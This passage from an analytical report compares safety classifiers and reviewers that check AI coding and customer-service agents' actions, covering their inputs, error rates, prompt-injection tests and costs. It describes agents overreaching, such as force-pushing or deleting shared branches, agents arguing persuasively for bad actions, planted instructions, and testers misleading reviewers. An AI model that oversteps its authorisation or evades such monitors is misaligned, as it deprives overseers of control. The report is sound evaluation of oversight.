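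Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code runs tools that only read or search without this check, and it allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project folder. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as permission to run every Python command, because such a rule could let dangerous commands skip the check.

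The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-token answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model gets a second prompt with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the processing from the first.

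When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and has to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns control to the user, or stops the agent if it is running unattended.

### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the agent's own messages and all tool outputs.

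Anthropic removes the agent's messages because an agent might argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming that it created the files it is about to delete. PolicyGuard's verifier made this kind of mistake when it accepted the agent's claim about a gift card. Removing tool outputs protects the classifier from planted instructions. If a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address, the classifier never sees the file, but it can see that the user didn't ask the agent to send them. A separate scanner looks for planted instructions in tool outputs and warns the agent about them.

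Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it was given the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

The classifier loses information about where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a search or invented it.

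The loss would be much greater in customer service. When a customer says "yes", this classifier would receive the answer but not the agent's message listing the details, so it couldn't determine what the customer had agreed to. It would also lack the customer's booking time and insurance status. PolicyGuard's full shared context provides this evidence but exposes the verifier to the agent's claims and to planted text.

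Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts. It sees the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and before an upload it checks whether the destination is public or private. A customer-service verifier could use a similar compromise, with ordinary code passing it the booking date and insurance status but no free text from the record.

### Rules about authorisation and danger

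The classifier's rules cover how dangerous an action is and whether the user authorised it. They list more than 20 kinds of action to block by default, such as deleting data irreversibly, sending private data outside the organisation, turning off security logs, and changing shared systems without review. The classifier also checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user asked for this particular action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

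A programmer can usually authorise a risky command by asking for it explicitly, but a customer can't authorise a refund that company policy forbids. Auto mode's closest equivalent to such a policy is a "hard deny", which blocks an action even if the user requests it. Organisations can add their own hard denies and list the repositories, storage and web domains they trust. Some company rules, such as one about offering travel insurance, have little to do with danger. Anthropic's published tests measure dangerous and unauthorised actions, so they don't show how well the classifier would enforce a company's procedures.

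### Published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, on real cases in which Claude had overreached, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| Version | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

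The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it omits overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

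The false-block rate comes from a much larger sample, although Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 40 or so blocked calls were harmless. If errors were independent, a 0.4% rate would still mean about a 33% chance of at least one false block in a session with 100 checked calls. After most such blocks, the agent only has to try again, because it can usually find a different route.

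*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a denial by the classifier. Gusto sees this as a sign that the classifier is working, but the figure doesn't measure how many denials were correct. One Gusto engineer still checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure.

### The comparison with human approval

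Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic later extended this to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which describes the product as of 12 November, lists exceptions, including unattended runs, which start in manual mode.

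To justify the change, Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

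| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but the design probably exaggerates it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them. The dangerous command also replaced an unrelated request, which may have made it easier for the classifier to detect that the user hadn't asked for it. Real overreach tends to resemble the assigned task, and the classifier missed more of it (17%, compared with 11% here). Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and the study didn't measure false blocks.

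The result is good evidence that people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them. It doesn't show that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic conceded in its earlier account that replacing careful manual review with auto mode is "arguably a regression".

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out every session that wasn't flagged.

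### Codex's approval review

Codex reviews fewer actions because it runs most of them inside a sandbox. When the agent needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer decides whether to allow it. According to OpenAI, this reviewer reads a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and outputs. OpenAI deliberately withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning, so the design is much closer to PolicyGuard's shared context than to auto mode.

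Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the reviewer judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

They also measured the reviewer's accuracy:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
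| Artificial cases of overreach | 90.3% denied |
| Artificial prompt injections (three attack types) | 99.3% denied |
| Artificial prompt injections (all attack types) | 90.2% denied |

These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI's reviewer denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, but people approve almost everything, so some of those denials may have been right. As a share of all actions, including those in the sandbox, the figure is 0.07%. OpenAI used artificial cases of overreach where Anthropic used real ones, and it doesn't give the sizes of its test sets. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

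A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer receives the approval but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. An airline could use the same arrangement to let a supervisor approve some exceptions but not others.

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test both auto mode and Codex's reviewer on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each scenario ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer on.

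The test provides clearer evidence that Codex's reviewer helps than that Anthropic's auto mode does, and it doesn't show that auto mode is the better verifier. Without a verifier, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) succeeded without the reviewer and 42 succeeded with it. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

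### What a check costs

Research papers give more detail about costs than either company does, but they don't all count the same things:

| System | Extra cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.7 to 1.6 cents per airline conversation | Increase in the whole bill |
| ToolGuard | 0.4 to 5.8 cents per airline conversation | Increase in the whole bill |
| PolicyGuide | 34 to 56 cents per conversation | Verifier calls only |
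| JevAct with Kev-27B | 0.15 to 0.17 cents per airline conversation | The judge's computing time only |
| Triad and Triad-Safety | 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens | Planner, actor and verifier together, with no price |

The PolicyGuard and ToolGuard figures come from Kang and colleagues' published totals for 200 conversations per setting. With GPT 5.4, for example, PolicyGuard raised the total cost from $10.83 to $13.08, an increase of about 1.1 cents per conversation. The paper also gives an overhead of $0.56 "per-trial", where a trial is one pass through all 50 tasks.

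| Acting agent | PolicyGuard's extra cost | ToolGuard's extra cost | Average time, no check → PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 1.1 cents | 0.4 cents | 32.4 → 45.3 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 38.7 → 57.7 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7 cents | 1.5 cents | 67.5 → 112.3 seconds |

ToolGuard's checks don't call a language model, yet with Sonnet and Gemini it cost more than PolicyGuard, probably because its blocks made conversations longer and the acting agent has to reread the conversation at every turn. That cost excludes the lookups ToolGuard's code makes to fetch records for itself. Kang and colleagues estimate 7 to 10 of these lookups per conversation on action tasks, with low and high estimates running from about 3 to 16. They based these estimates on the code and did not count actual lookups. The lookups would put extra load on a company's booking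 system.

PolicyGuard's delay is a bigger drawback than its cost. It added about 13 seconds per conversation with GPT 5.4, 19 with Sonnet and 45 with Gemini. With GPT 5.4 as the verifier, a typical approved call took 7.9 seconds and there were 1.27 checks per conversation, so waiting for verdicts accounts for about 10 of the 13 seconds. The extra turns after a block probably account for most of the rest. The wait comes just before a booking or cancellation, when a customer may already expect a pause. The experiments didn't use prompt caching, which could have shortened it.

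### A smaller verifier

Replacing the GPT 5.4 verifier with GPT 5.4 mini removed nearly all of the delay. The typical check took 2.6 seconds, and the average conversation took 32.8 seconds, compared with 32.4 seconds without a verifier. Some of this reduction may come from the smaller model's behaviour, since each conversation also had fewer checks on average.

Using the smaller model lowered pass^4 by six points, or three of the 50 airline tasks. Kang and colleagues put the financial saving at about 13%. If that refers to the whole bill, it is less than a cent per conversation. An airline would therefore choose the smaller model for its speed, and might keep the larger one for calls where a mistake is expensive, such as refunds.

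### Checking at every message

PolicyGuide costs far more than PolicyGuard because its verifier runs each time the customer writes. On airline tasks, *PolicyGuide* reports 7.56 verifier calls per conversation, costing about 40 cents in total. It makes roughly six times as many calls as PolicyGuard, and each call costs about six times as much. Every call includes the policy and the whole workflow graph, around 32,000 tokens, but 88% of this text can be reused from earlier calls at a lower price. About 70% of the cost is for the verifier's output, because it writes out its evidence for each step, so shortening that output would be the most direct way to save money.

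Conversations also took about 5.5 times as long. In retail, the average rose from 34.6 to 193.6 seconds, which is about 21 extra seconds per verifier call. These times include replies from a simulated customer, which a model produces in seconds. Real people reply more slowly, so their conversations would grow by a smaller proportion, but they would still wait longer for every answer, even to simple questions.

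Whether this is worth paying depends on the domain. Combining these fees with the success rates on single attempts gives a rough price for each additional success compared with no verifier:

PolicyGuard, airline: $2.25 / 14 extra successes ≈ $0.16

PolicyGuide, airline: $80 / 27 extra successes ≈ $3.00

PolicyGuide, telecom: $254 / 220 extra successes ≈ $1.15

PolicyGuide's fees come from one run per task and cover only the verifier, so the last two figures are approximate. In telecom, where PolicyGuard barely helped, paying about a dollar per extra solved problem could still be cheaper than a call to human staff. In the airline domain, this price is hard to justify for PolicyGuide's extra successes over PolicyGuard.

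### Costs outside the judge

*Think Before You Act* calculates that JevAct's judge costs almost nothing, assuming a rented graphics processor that costs $2 an hour and is never idle. If the processor were busy only a tenth of the time, the judge would cost about 1.7 cents per conversation with GPT-4.1 as the agent. That is close to the 2.3 cents for using GPT-4.1 itself as the judge, where the company pays only for what it uses.

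The estimate also leaves out the acting agent's extra work, which can cost far more than the judge. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 read an average of 130,600 tokens per conversation without JevAct and 167,300 with it. At the list price of $2 per million tokens, that adds about 7 cents per conversation, much of which pays for useful troubleshooting that the agent would otherwise have skipped. On airline tasks, the difference was only about a third of a cent.

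Sah and colleagues count tokens for the whole agent, which captures this kind of growth. With GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, Triad-Safety raised the average from 32,500 tokens per conversation to 90,100. Tokens rose faster than model calls, which went from 11.6 to 25.0, because each call also processed more text. Some conversations used far more tokens than the average. With GLM-4-9B and Triad, one airline conversation in 20 used at least 355,000. These totals include a planner as well as a verifier, and they count reused tokens the same as new ones, so they overstate what a verifier alone would add to the cost.

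Anthropic and OpenAI keep costs down mainly by limiting what they check. In OpenAI's example, Codex's sandbox made review unnecessary for 93% of actions. In Anthropic's auto mode, the slower second stage would run on only about one in 12 harmless calls that reach the classifier. Anthropic says only that its classifier uses "a small number of extra tokens" per tool call, and it stopped charging subscribers for them in August 2026. Neither company has published how long its checks take.
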